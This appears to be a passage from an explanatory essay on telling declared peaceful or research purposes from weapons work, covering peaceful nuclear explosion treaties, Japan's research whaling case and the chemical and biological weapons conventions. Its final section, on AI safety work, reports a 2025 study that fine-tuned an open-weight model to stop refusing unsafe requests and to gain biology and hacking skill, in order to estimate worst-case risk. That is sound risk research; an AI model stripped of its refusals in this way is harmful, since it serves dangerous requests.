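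Buchheim did not say what harm the loophole would do when the size limit was the same everywhere. The harm may have been that yields were harder to measure away from known test sites. The strength of the seismic signal from a given yield depends on the rock, so the 1974 treaty confines weapon tests to specified sites and requires each country to share information about the geology of its sites. Each country must also share the yields of two past explosions from each testing area so that the other can calibrate its instruments.

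Harold Agnew, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, would guarantee American estimates of Soviet yields only to within a factor of two, a range he gave as 75 to 300 kilotons. Fri said that the likely error was smaller. The error would presumably have been larger in unfamiliar rock, and a weapon designer could have used that uncertainty to exceed the limit.

The American delegation certainly had this worry. The State Department's *Telegram 77350 From the Department of State* (1975) gives it as the reason for seeking the lower limit of 100 kilotons on contained PNEs. But none of the American documents connects the worry to the agreed statement, so that link is an inference. The worry also explains the statement only in part, because the rule on development testing applies to explosions of every size, including a one-kiloton test that nobody would mistake for one above 150 kilotons.

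A more general reason is that the 1974 treaty also restricts where and how often each country tests weapons. Neither restriction would have had much effect if a laboratory could develop explosives by testing them in any remote borehole and reporting the tests as peaceful. Buchheim seems to have had something like this in mind, because when the reporter suggested that the statement closed the loop to the 1974 treaty, he answered "Precisely".

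Equal limits left two other possible gains, and the protocol deals with both. One was data on weapons effects, since a shallow explosion produces effects at the surface that a deep one doesn't. The protocol therefore sets a minimum depth for every PNE:

minimum depth in metres = 30 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3.4)

This comes to 30 metres for one kiloton and about 131 metres for 150 kilotons. Buchheim said the rule's only purpose was to prevent weapons-effects testing.

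The other gain came from group explosions, which may total up to 1,500 kilotons, though no single explosion in the group may exceed 150. From far away, seismographs register only the total, so small explosions could fall short of their announced yields and hide a large one, as Scowcroft had feared. The protocol rules out larger versions of this scheme by allowing at most five explosions with planned yields of 50 kilotons or less in any group above 500 kilotons.

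### Peaceful explosions under a complete test ban

In November 1976, six months after signing the PNE Treaty, the Soviet Union proposed a draft treaty that would ban all nuclear weapon tests but not PNEs. Warnke told the senators that this exclusion prevented even a temporary halt to testing. If both countries suspended their weapon tests, he said, the Soviet Union would continue its PNEs, and the United States could not be sure that the Soviets were gaining no weapons benefits from them.

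The Special Coordination Committee's working group agreed unanimously that a ban on all nuclear explosions would be better for American security. In case Moscow refused, it also looked for a safe way to allow PNEs. None of the checks it considered would have given adequate assurance that the country setting off the explosion gained nothing for its weapons. The group therefore turned to schemes in which the United States would learn at least as much as the Soviet Union, which was the equal-limit idea applied to information instead of yield. It considered four:

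- Each country could register a few explosive designs, and observers would compare the electronic signals and radioactive residue from each explosion with the register. But a country could register a weapon already in its stockpile and use civil projects to check that it still worked.
- The two countries could deposit several years' supply of explosives in a store under international watch. Some of these might also be stockpile weapons, and restocking the store could bring in new designs.
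- The observing country could supply and fire the explosive itself. This would make it very hard to substitute a weapon, but the melted rock left behind would reveal the supplier's design to its rival.
- The two countries could run a joint programme and share or jointly develop the designs. Critics might reasonably call this joint weapons development.

The register has the same gap that the agreed statement leaves for stockpile weapons. The gap hardly mattered while weapon tests were legal, but under a complete ban, checking stockpile weapons would be among the most useful things a country could do with an exemption for peaceful explosions.

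The group also considered exempting only the Kama–Pechora canal from the size limit. The project might have taken ten years, so the narrower exemption would not have reduced the weapons benefits much, and other countries could have objected that only the Soviet Union gained. The excavation would also have conflicted with the 1963 rule on debris.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated over a complete test ban from 1977 to 1980. Britain, speaking for all three, told the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that a protocol forming an integral part of the treaty would deal with peaceful explosions. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the later test ban negotiations, the idea that came out of these talks was to suspend peaceful explosions until someone found a way to carry them out without any military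 benefit. Explosions above 150 kilotons had been treated similarly in 1976, when they were prohibited for the time being without being ruled out in principle. The three governments issued a joint report on 30 July 1980, but the talks ended that year without a treaty.

By the time wider negotiations began in 1994, the Soviet programme was over and China was the main defender of PNEs. It proposed banning only weapon test explosions, which would have left peaceful ones legal. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals should not permanently give up a promising technology, and that strict approval procedures and on-site monitoring could prevent misuse. According to the Acronym Institute, officials from Russia's atomic energy ministry supplied data to support the claim that PNEs could be safe and economic.

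In February 1996, Iran proposed a compromise that would let four-fifths of the treaty's members approve a particular explosion. Some governments liked it because they expected that no request would ever win so many votes. Japan, Canada, Australia and Germany opposed it because they feared that any right to PNEs would give the nuclear powers an excuse to keep their explosive design teams and laboratories going indefinitely. This objection applies even to an honest civil programme, since it would still keep the designers in practice.

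Article I of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", which includes explosions declared peaceful. China accepted this wording in return for a clause, proposed by Canada, that lets any member ask a review conference to consider permitting peaceful nuclear explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it must work out an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits". The members would then have to adopt the amendment by consensus at a second conference.

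This condition is stricter than the American criterion of 1974, which covered only benefits that the limit on weapon tests would otherwise deny. If Starbird was right that nobody can show the absence of military benefit, no proposal could meet this condition. China has not been able to submit one, because the first review conference is due ten years after the treaty enters into force, and the treaty has not yet entered into force.

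## How could observers check a stated purpose without seeing the device?

Observers could measure the size of an explosion without seeing the explosive, but they could judge its purpose only from the surroundings. The 1976 protocol to the PNE Treaty kept them away from the explosive because neither government would show its designs to the other. The protocol, which NTI reproduces in full, has pages on measuring yield and only a few lines on confirming purpose. A new protocol in 1990 extended yield measurement to smaller explosions but dropped the observers' express right to compare the site with the stated purpose.

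### What the host had to declare

The host (the country carrying out the explosion) had to send its first notice at least 90 days before its engineers began lowering explosives into the ground, or 180 days if the total planned yield exceeded 100 kilotons. Its other duties also grew with the yield:

| Total planned yield | What the host owed the other country |
|---|---|
| Any | The purpose, date, yield, location to within 4 km and type of rock, plus any project features that bear on yield or purpose |
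| Above 50 kilotons | The number of explosives, and the yield, depth, position and timing of each |
| Above 75 kilotons | A detailed survey of the rock around each explosive |
| Above 100 kilotons | A map of the area and a list of the project's facilities with their purposes; access for observers, if both countries agreed |
| Above 150 kilotons | Access for observers by right, with instruments to measure each explosion |
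| Above 500 kilotons | Permission for the observers to run a network of seismographs around the site |

A group explosion was two or more explosions set off no more than five seconds apart, at sites that could be connected by lines no longer than 40 kilometres each. The group's total yield determined which rules applied. No single explosion could exceed 150 kilotons, so any permitted explosion with a higher total yield was a group explosion.

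The host had to report the actual time and yield within 90 days of the explosion. The other country could ask for clarification for up to a year, and the host had 30 days to answer. In an emergency, the host could give as little as 30 days' notice if the yield was no more than 100 kilotons.

These steps were scaled to the risk of a hidden explosion above 150 kilotons. The State Department's briefing paper for its NATO allies described the checks as "proportional to the possibility of evasion" of that limit. But the risk of a false purpose is at least as great for small explosions, since most weapon tests were small. The same paper claimed "a basic capability at all yields" to confirm that the circumstances fitted the stated purpose. That seems generous, because it also acknowledged that no observers would attend explosions below 100 kilotons. For those, the other country would have had only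 the host's description to compare with satellite pictures and seismic records.

### Measuring the yield

The American method was SLIFER, the crushed-cable technique, which Marcum describes in *Status of PNE Negotiations*. Engineers run a coaxial cable from a recorder at the surface down the hole to the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable as it moves outward, and the recorder tracks how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives the shock outward faster, so the record of length against time gives the yield to within 20 to 30 percent. The Soviet delegation accepted the method at the end of October 1975.

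This was far more accurate than distant seismographs, which the director of Los Alamos would guarantee only to within a factor of two. Starbird told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the most accurate way to find a yield was to drill back into the ground after the explosion and take samples. But the melted rock would also have revealed a good deal about the design of the explosive, whereas a cable registers only the shock.

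The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume of rock, so an explosive eight times as large produces much the same shock at twice the distance. The protocol therefore sets most of its distances by the cube root of the yield. For explosives of 20 kilotons or more, the lower end of the cable had to be this far from the bottom of the canister that held the explosive:

distance in metres = 3 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3)

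Below 20 kilotons, the multiplier was 3.5.

A shock travels differently through granite, wet clay and empty space, so observers also needed to know what lay around the cable. They could examine rock cores and watch the host drill the cable's hole or a second one nearby. The host had to report any known cavity near the explosive that was larger than one cubic metre. It also had to fill the hole around the cable with material at least 70% as dense as the surrounding rock, and observers could take a sample of each batch.

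In groups above 500 kilotons, the observers could also set up seismographs within 15 kilometres of the explosives, with up to five more stations than there were explosives. The seismographs were meant to detect any undeclared explosion, because the cables measured only the declared ones.

### Judging the purpose

The protocol let observers confirm that local circumstances, including the project's facilities, were "consistent with the stated peaceful purposes". For explosions above 100 kilotons, if both countries had agreed to having observers present, they could visit the facilities that the host had listed. Above 150 kilotons, they could also visit other places within 10 kilometres of the explosives, along agreed routes. They could watch the host's staff lower each explosive and seal the hole, and keep the entrance in view until everyone withdrew for the firing.

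The protocol barred observers from the inside of the canister, from any document describing the design, and from the equipment for controlling and firing the explosive. The ban covered access by "physical, visual or technical means", so using a detector to read the contents through the canister wall would also have violated it. The host had to keep design documents out of places where they would get in the observers' way. Otherwise, it could have closed off parts of the site by putting secret documents there.

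"Consistent with" is a weak standard because a drilling rig and a half-built pipeline would fit a declared gas project just as well if the canister held a new warhead. Starbird made this point about signs of a civil use. Observers also had no right to the most useful evidence on development testing, which was a record of whether the host had fired the same design before.

For explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons, the two countries could agree to admit observers only if they thought it appropriate "for the confirmation of the yield". Doubts about purpose were not a ground for sending observers, though once on site they could check the purpose too.

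### Four explosives of 50 kilotons

Suppose Soviet engineers want to break up a body of ore with four explosives of 50 kilotons, each in its own hole, fired a few thousandths of a second apart. The total is 200 kilotons. American observers may therefore attend by right and measure all four yields, but they may not set up seismographs. The cube root of 50 is about 3.68, and the main figures follow from the protocol's formulas:

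- **Notice:** 180 days before the engineers begin lowering the explosives, because the total exceeds 100 kilotons.
- **Minimum depth:** 30 × 50^(1/3.4) ≈ 95 metres. The formula uses the yield of each explosive, not the total.
- **Rock survey:** 30 × 3.68 ≈ 110 metres in every direction from each explosive.
- **End of each cable:** 3 × 3.68 ≈ 11 metres from the bottom of the canister.
- **Observers:** the number of explosives plus seven, which makes 11. An earlier team to check the geology may have one person per hole plus three, which makes seven.

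The holes also have to be far enough apart that one explosion does not crush its neighbour's cable. Each explosive must be at least 10 × 3.68 metres, or about 37 metres, from any other explosive's cable. If the distance is 100 metres, the second explosive must fire within (100 − 37) ÷ 6 ≈ 10.5 milliseconds of the first. Dividing by six allows for a shock that travels six metres per millisecond, which would still be at least 37 metres from the second cable when the second explosive fires.

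The observers may arrive 20 days before the explosives go down the holes and stay until five days after it is safe to return to the site. With an error of 30 percent, the cables should show between 35 and 65 kilotons for each explosive announced as 50 kilotons. They would reveal a 300-kiloton weapon in one of the holes, but they could not expose a test of a new 50-kiloton weapon design, because its yield would match the host's announcement.

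### Instruments that both sides could trust

The observers' equipment itself caused suspicion. Iklé told reporters, in the White House's *Press Conference* (1976), that Soviet negotiators feared hidden bugs and wanted to take the instruments apart. The Americans feared that the instruments would no longer work after being in Soviet hands, so each side wanted to be the last to have custody of them.

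The solution was for the observing country to send two identical sets of equipment. At least 150 days before the explosives were placed underground, it lent the host a sample set with its design details, and the host had to return the set within 60 days. The observing country then delivered the two sets in sealed containers. The host chose one for the observers to use and could dismantle the other. Since the observing country could not predict the choice, a bug in either set had an even chance of being discovered. The host never opened the set it sent to the site, so it had no opportunity to sabotage it.

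The recorders worked on the same principle. Each set contained two, which ran at the same time. Both countries received copies of the data, and a random draw decided which recorder the observers took home. The host could keep the other for up to 30 days. The observers also supplied instant cameras and said what they wanted photographed, but the host's staff took the pictures, so the host could be sure that nobody had photographed anything else. Both sides got a copy of each picture on the spot.

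The Energy Research and Development Administration told the Senate committee that it had spent about $7.6 million on preparations by 1977. It put the cost of a first deployment, for a group explosion of 500 to 1,500 kilotons, at $1,756,000. That would pay for 23 people, four instrument vans, eight diesel generators and 32 reels of cable. Transport made up about $1.5 million of the total, including $350,000 to ship the sample set for the host to study. These sums were modest compared with the roughly $221 million the government was spending on nuclear weapon tests that year.

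Mahlon Gates, who managed the agency's Nevada office, said his teams had trained in field exercises and could go if the Soviet Union announced a project. Most of the candidates he described had other full-time jobs, many at the weapons laboratories. Experience there would have helped them recognise weapon-test equipment.

American officials were nonetheless content not to send the observer teams. Iklé said that on-site inspection was "not a purpose in and by itself". Warnke told the senators that the Soviet Union would have to admit observers or give up the projects that required them, and that he would prefer it to give up the projects.

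### What happened in a doubtful case

Suppose the observers at the ore project notice a heavy cable running from one of the holes to a trailer that isn't on the host's list. They can ask about it, request a photograph of the outside of the trailer, and report to their government. They can't stop the explosion, because the protocol gives the host "sole and exclusive control" over it.

Their government could then take the matter to the Joint Consultative Commission, the two countries' forum for questions about compliance. Starbird said that if the United States suspected a yield violation, even one much smaller than a factor of two, it would go to the commission and ask for an explanation. The commission could also discuss the trailer, since its remit covered ambiguous situations, but it could not rule on the trailer's purpose.

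The observing country could also have announced its suspicions publicly, but it might have been unable to publish the evidence for them. The 1976 protocol allowed it to publish the host's data, or its own observers' measurements, only with the host's agreement. It could issue a statement after the explosion if the statement revealed no information in which the host had proprietary rights.

Gates listed several practical questions that the commission would also have to settle before any deployment, including ports of entry, medical supplies and the status of reserve team members. He thought none of them was serious enough to delay planning.

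### What the 1990 protocol changed

George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the new protocol in Washington on 1 June 1990. An online copy of the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) includes its full text. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty on underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes* (1993) prints the protocol with the agreed statement of 1976, so the rule on development testing carried over unchanged.

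The checks on yield became much stricter. The observing country may now measure the yield of any single or group explosion above 50 kilotons by tracking the shock wave close to the explosive. In 1976 it could do so only for group explosions above 150 kilotons. Its own staff now install the sensors, rather than the host's. For explosions above 35 kilotons, it may instead send inspectors to check the rock, the depth and the placing of the explosives. The threshold for using a local network of seismographs fell from 500 kilotons to 150.

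Two further rules deal with ways of hiding a large yield. An explosion in a large cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, so the host may not fire more than 35 kilotons in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres unless both countries agree on how to check it. A spherical cavity of that size would be about 34 metres across. Group explosions above 150 kilotons may go ahead only after both countries agree on specific procedures, which in effect gives each a veto. The four-explosive project would have to wait for that agreement and then at least another 150 days.

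The 1990 protocol states that every underground nuclear explosion outside the test sites counts as a PNE and is subject to the whole treaty. This puts Warnke's distinction by place into the text, so a host can't escape the checks by calling an explosion something else. Purpose still matters, because the host must report any change of purpose and, if the change calls for more extensive checks, wait 90 days before lowering the explosives.

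Inspectors no longer have the right to confirm that local circumstances fit the stated purpose. They may still visit the project's facilities, and the host must still list what each one is for. The definition of on-site inspection also includes confirming the data the host has provided, so an inspector could argue that this extends to the purpose. But the specific rights listed after the definition concern rock, cavities, depths and positions.

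The duty to declare a purpose also became narrower. In 1976 it applied to every explosion, but the 1990 protocol requires advance notice of the purpose only for explosions above 35 kilotons. For smaller explosions, the host must give the planned firing time two days ahead and the actual time afterward. The protocol gives no reason for either change. One likely explanation is that the negotiators concentrated on yields above 150 kilotons because the American complaints of the previous decade had been about those.

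### What the checks would have caught and missed

When a group explosion totalled more than 150 kilotons, the 1976 checks would almost certainly have caught a grossly oversized explosive, because the observers measured the yield in every hole. The checks were less decisive near the 150-kiloton limit for a single explosive. A 180-kiloton explosive could have given a reading of 140, which the host could have presented as lawful. When the group totalled more than 500 kilotons, the seismographs would probably also have revealed an undeclared explosion.

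Observers would also have recognised a crude sham, such as a canal project with no roads, surveyors or earth-moving machines. They would have had a good chance of spotting equipment that was plainly there only to test weapons or their effects, which the agreed statement excludes. Weapons laboratories often used open pipes to carry radiation from an underground explosion to their instruments, but in these large groups the rules on filling the hole required the host to fill any pipe near the explosive whose cross-section exceeded ten square centimetres. This requirement was meant to protect the yield measurement, but it would also have made many weapon experiments harder.

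A development test inside a genuine project would probably have passed. The observers might have noticed hints, such as an unusual number of cables or a yield far from the announced figure. If an explosive meant to release 50 kilotons had released 10, they would have had reason to ask whether the design had ever been fired before. But the host could have replied that a proven device had failed, and the observers had no right to anything that would settle the matter. If the new design had worked as planned, the yield would have matched the announced figure and given them no reason to ask.

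A host could also have avoided observers by spacing out the explosions. If the engineers at the ore project fire their four explosives six seconds apart, they count under the 1976 protocol as four separate explosions of 50 kilotons each instead of a group. The notice period then halves to 90 days, and no observers from the other country visit the site. This hardly weakens checks on the yield limit, because distant seismographs can tell the shocks apart more easily. The 1990 protocol partly closes the gap in observation, since each explosion is above 35 kilotons and therefore open to inspection.

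Neither protocol provides for observers at a single explosion of 35 kilotons or less, and most explosions in the Soviet programme were smaller than that. A laboratory could have tested a new design within that limit in a gas-field borehole with no foreign observer present, and under the 1990 protocol it would not have had to state a purpose.

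## How have other treaties and courts judged a claim of research?

Treaties on whaling, chemical weapons and biological weapons all permit some otherwise forbidden activity if it is for research or defence. In the main whaling case, judges asked whether a programme's size made sense for its stated aims. The chemical treaty limits how much of the most dangerous agents a country may make and where it may make them. The biological treaty separates permitted from forbidden activity by its purpose and has no inspectors.

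Limits on quantity are the easiest to check, and they work even when the permitted and forbidden activities are physically the same. But they do little to stop a laboratory from learning how to make a weapon. The PNE Treaty addressed that concern by allowing development testing only at weapon test sites.

### Japan's research whaling

Killing a whale for science is much like killing one for meat. Under Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention, a member government may let its nationals kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever number it "thinks fit", and the whalers may sell the meat. This exemption became far more important in 1982, when the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan began JARPA, a research programme in the Antarctic, in the first season after the moratorium took effect for Japan. Over 18 years, Japanese whalers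 killed more than 6,700 minke whales under the programme. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 and roughly doubled the yearly target.

Australia sued in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice considered the treaty's phrase "for purposes of scientific research" in two parts. The Court first asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and accepted that it broadly did. It declined to define science, and it rejected a four-part definition from one of Australia's experts because it described good research rather than research in general. The Court then asked whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, which it took to mean that the programme's design and conduct were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives".

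This test does not depend on motive. The Court accepted that governments often have several goals, and that a programme is not unlawful just because an official also wants to keep whalers employed. But the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed. The Court also expected Japan, which had issued the permits, to explain the basis for them.

### Sample sizes, catches and results

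JARPA II aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Much of the case concerned where these numbers came from. Statisticians can calculate how many animals a study needs, but the answer depends heavily on what they decide to look for. One of Japan's questions was whether the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant was changing. If the share started at 90 percent, the planners' own table gave these yearly samples:

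| Rate of decline to detect | Six-year study | Twelve-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,617 whales | 213 whales |
| 1.5 percent | 663 whales | 87 whales |
| 2 percent | 348 whales | 45 whales |

The Court looked for Japan's reasons for choosing one row or column over another, without trying to decide which was scientifically best. For most of the research questions, it found very little explanation. It noted that the choices consistently led to a total of about 850, which supported Australia's claim that the planners had started with the total and worked backwards.

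The plan was also inconsistent. Japan justified the larger minke catch mainly by the need to study the whole ecosystem and how the three species compete for food, but it used a six-year period for minke whales and a twelve-year period for fin and humpback whales. Japan calculated that it needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a change in the age at which they mature, but it set the target for each at 50. Japan's expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, described the fin whale proposal as "not very well conceived", although he thought the minke target was about right.

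The actual catches weakened Japan's case further. The whalers took 853 minke whales in the first season, but they averaged about 450 a year and took only 103 in 2012–13. Over seven seasons they killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan blamed a ship fire and sabotage by anti-whaling activists for the minke shortfall, and said that smaller catches could still produce useful results if it extended the research or accepted less precision. This argument was damaging because it implied that the programme had never needed 850 whales a year. Japan also left its aims and targets unchanged after it stopped trying to catch one of the three species.

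By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's stated aims. The Court also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by relying more on methods such as skin samples and satellite tags.

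On 31 March 2014, the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside the research exemption, and ordered Japan to revoke them. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the research plan for scientific review. Japan had therefore declared its programme properly, but the Court did not accept that the declared purpose justified it.

The Court did consider some evidence of motive. It quoted the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who had told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". The numbers would probably have been enough to decide the case without this remark, but a case with weaker numbers might have depended on such evidence.

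### The dissenting judges

The four dissenters mostly objected that the Court had answered the wrong question. Abraham (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham*, argued that "for purposes of" refers to a government's actual aim. On this view, a badly designed study is still a study, and its flaws do not make it commercial. He also thought the Court had in effect accused Japan of bad faith while claiming not to. He wrote that "doubts are not proof" and argued that the Court should have presumed good faith instead of holding every doubt against Japan.

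*Whaling in the Antarctic (diss. op. Owada)* (2014) argues that judges are not qualified to assess research design, which the convention leaves to the Whaling Commission and its Scientific Committee. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) points out that the reasonableness test appears nowhere in the convention, and calls it paradoxical that a programme could be scientific research without being for purposes of scientific research.

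Yusuf's paradox has a fairly simple answer, because a programme can do real science with some of the whales it kills and still kill more than the science requires. Owada's objection is harder to dismiss, since the Court spent many pages on statistics while insisting that it was not judging the science. The Court mostly avoided this problem by relying on Japan's own figures and on points where both sides' experts agreed.

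Abraham was closer to the majority than his tone suggests. He would have ruled against Japan if its methods had been manifestly unsuitable for its aims, or if the catch had been manifestly excessive. Both tests, like the majority's, compare a stated purpose with what the country did. Abraham and the majority disagreed over how large the mismatch must be and who loses when the evidence is unclear. This matters in practice because the country making the declaration usually holds most of the evidence, so under Abraham's rule Japan could have benefited from explaining less.

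### What Japan did next

Japan submitted a new Antarctic plan, NEWREP-A, which targeted only minke whales, at 333 a year. A document from the Fisheries Agency of Japan sets out Japan's response to each of the Court's criticisms, including work on estimating a whale's age from DNA instead of killing it. In October 2015, Japan also stopped allowing other countries to sue it at the Court over marine living resources. It left the Whaling Commission in 2019, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

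The judgment led Japan to reduce its catch and justify its plan better, but it could not settle whether Japan wanted the data or the meat. A government that knows the test can design a programme to pass it, but it still has to keep the programme to a size it can defend. This limits the harm if the harm depends on the programme's size, as it does with whaling.

### Limits on chemical agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making toxic chemicals for use as weapons. But armies need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes, so the convention's definition of permitted purposes includes work "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons" (text from India's national authority, NACWC).

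The convention does not rely on that definition alone. For the chemicals on its strictest list, Schedule 1, which includes sarin, VX and mustard gas, it also restricts where a country may make them and how much. The Federation of American Scientists has a copy of the production rules, and the full text is in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections. The main limits are:

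| Where | Permitted purposes | Most it may make in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | Limited by the national total of one tonne |
| One other facility per country | Protective | 10 kg |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg each |
| Laboratories exempt from declaration | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each |

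A country may not hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year from all sources. At the main facility, no reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. These equipment limits make it harder to exceed the one-tonne limit in secret.

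The rules are stricter for protective research than for medical research. A university may make 50 grams of a listed agent for a cancer study without declaring it, but a defence laboratory that makes one gram to test a mask must do so at a declared facility. The PNE Treaty's rule on test sites works similarly.

A government must send a detailed technical description of a new small-scale facility at least 180 days before the facility starts work, and then report each year on what it makes, uses and stores. Inspectors visit and may install monitoring instruments. At the small-scale facility, their main task is to confirm the declared quantities and the one-tonne limit. At the 10 kg facilities, they also check that the quantities fit the needs of the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals. According to UK government guidance (2016), the general aim of an inspection is to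 check that the declaration is accurate and that activities are "consistent with the CWC".

That wording resembles the 1976 PNE protocol, but chemical inspectors have many more ways to check a claim. They can take samples, examine production records and compare what went into a process with what came out. A member that suspects an undeclared site can also request a challenge inspection, which the other country has no right to refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

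The limits work because chemical warfare requires a large amount of agent. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined, so one tonne would not last long on a battlefield. But even 10 kg of VX contains, in theory, a million lethal doses, since about 10 milligrams on the skin can kill an adult.

The limits also do little to restrict knowledge. A defence laboratory that makes a few grams of a new agent to test its masks learns whether the agent is stable, how toxic it is and whether existing masks stop it, which a weapons programme would also want to know.

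Another weakness is that limits on listed items tend to lag behind laboratories that are inventing new ones. Novichok nerve agents were not on Schedule 1 in 2018, when someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Making them as weapons was already illegal, but the numerical limits did not cover them. Members added them to the list in 2019, and a note from the OPCW (2020) explained that the existing declaration rules would apply to the new entries.

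### Purpose without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...". It sets no quantity limits, does not require members to declare their facilities and has no inspectors. Members have agreed to exchange information about their defence programmes each year, but nobody checks it. A quantity limit would be less useful here, since a laboratory with one vial of anthrax bacteria can grow more within days.

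The best-known dispute over defensive research began on 4 September 2001, when Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described three secret American projects in the *New York Times*:

- In Project Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, a small bomb for spreading bacteria. The copies had no fuse, and the testers filled them with harmless microbes.
- In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It also made only harmless microbes.
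- In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

All three projects had a plausible defensive purpose. The Soviet Union had run a huge illegal germ weapons programme after signing the treaty, and American officials wanted to understand what it had produced. But each also involved work that a weapons programme would do. Clear Vision was the hardest to defend, because the treaty separately bans weapons "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and that ban has no exception for protective work.

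One could argue that a copy of a germ bomb is designed for hostile use whoever builds it, or that the CIA had designed its copies to measure a threat. Clinton administration officials disagreed about this, according to the *Times*, but lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the work was defensive and therefore lawful.

They may well have been right about the intention. But the United States had judged its own projects in secret and left them out of its annual declarations. It is hard to imagine Washington accepting the same explanation from Iraq. Six weeks before the article appeared, the United States had also rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty, arguing that they would put defence and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats.

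No ruling followed. Treaty members can consult each other or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. An inspector at the test site would have seen people measuring how well a germ bomb worked, but would still have had to judge why they were doing it.

### Which test works when the activities look the same

The three treaties require an inspector to find out quite different things:

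| Test | What an inspector needs to know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling: is the programme reasonable for its stated aims? | The research plan, the reasons for its size, and the catches and results | A second purpose inside a programme of defensible size |
| Chemical: how much, and where? | Which chemicals each site makes and in what quantity | Secret sites, new agents and knowledge gained from small amounts |
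| Biological: is there a peaceful justification? | Why the laboratory is doing the work | Almost any weapons research that has a defensive explanation |

The chemical limits work best when the permitted and prohibited activities are identical, because an inspector can apply most of them without knowing the purpose. The PNE Treaty's size limit, which is the same for weapon tests and peaceful explosions, has the same advantage. Such limits are useful when the danger grows with the amount, but they would not have solved the problem of development testing, because designers can learn from a single explosion of ordinary size whether a new explosive works.

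Some of those explosions might have failed the whaling test. Engineers who want to fracture rock around a gas well have little reason to use an untried explosive if a proven one would do. Under that test, a government would have had to show that the design had worked before or explain why the project needed a new one. The PNE protocols never required this. The government could have claimed that the new explosive was cleaner, but nobody could have checked this without learning about the design.

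The whaling case also depended on a court that could draw conclusions from a poor explanation, a power the PNE Treaty's joint commission did not have.

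## When does an AI run declared as safety work also develop capabilities?

A training run develops capabilities if it produces a more capable model or if its developers learn from it how to build one. Much safety work does at least one of these, because researchers often have to train a model to find out how dangerous it could become or to make it behave better. Safety work overlaps most with capabilities work when researchers train a model to do dangerous tasks as well as it can, and when they run small experiments to predict how larger models will turn out. It overlaps least when they test a model without changing it.

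The table sorts the work that developers commonly describe as safety, evaluation or research.

| Kind of work | Do weights change? | Model left at the end | Knowledge that carries over to stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a fixed model | No | The same model | Test questions, and ways of using a model that raise its scores |
| Elicitation training | Yes | A model more able at the dangerous task | Data and methods that raised the ability |
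| Training misaligned models for study | Yes | A badly behaved model, often a small one | How bad behaviour arises and how to detect it |
| Alignment training | Yes | Often the product itself | Ways to shape behaviour, and some general lessons about training |
| Small experiments | Yes | Small models of little further use | Which designs and data work at larger scale |
| AI agents doing safety research | Yes, in the models they study | Retrained models | Training methods, and software for finding more |

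### Training a model to measure how dangerous it could be

In August 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone could download. Because users could retrain the models, testing only the released versions would not have shown what capabilities they could gain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on further training.

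The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Some of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. The rest taught it biology, using expert questions and a web browser, and cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles of the kind found in student competitions.

The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer and partly because it had become more capable. On one test of written answers about biological threats, the original version scored zero because it refused, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. The gap between those two scores is weak evidence of new ability, since the original version might also have scored well if it had answered.

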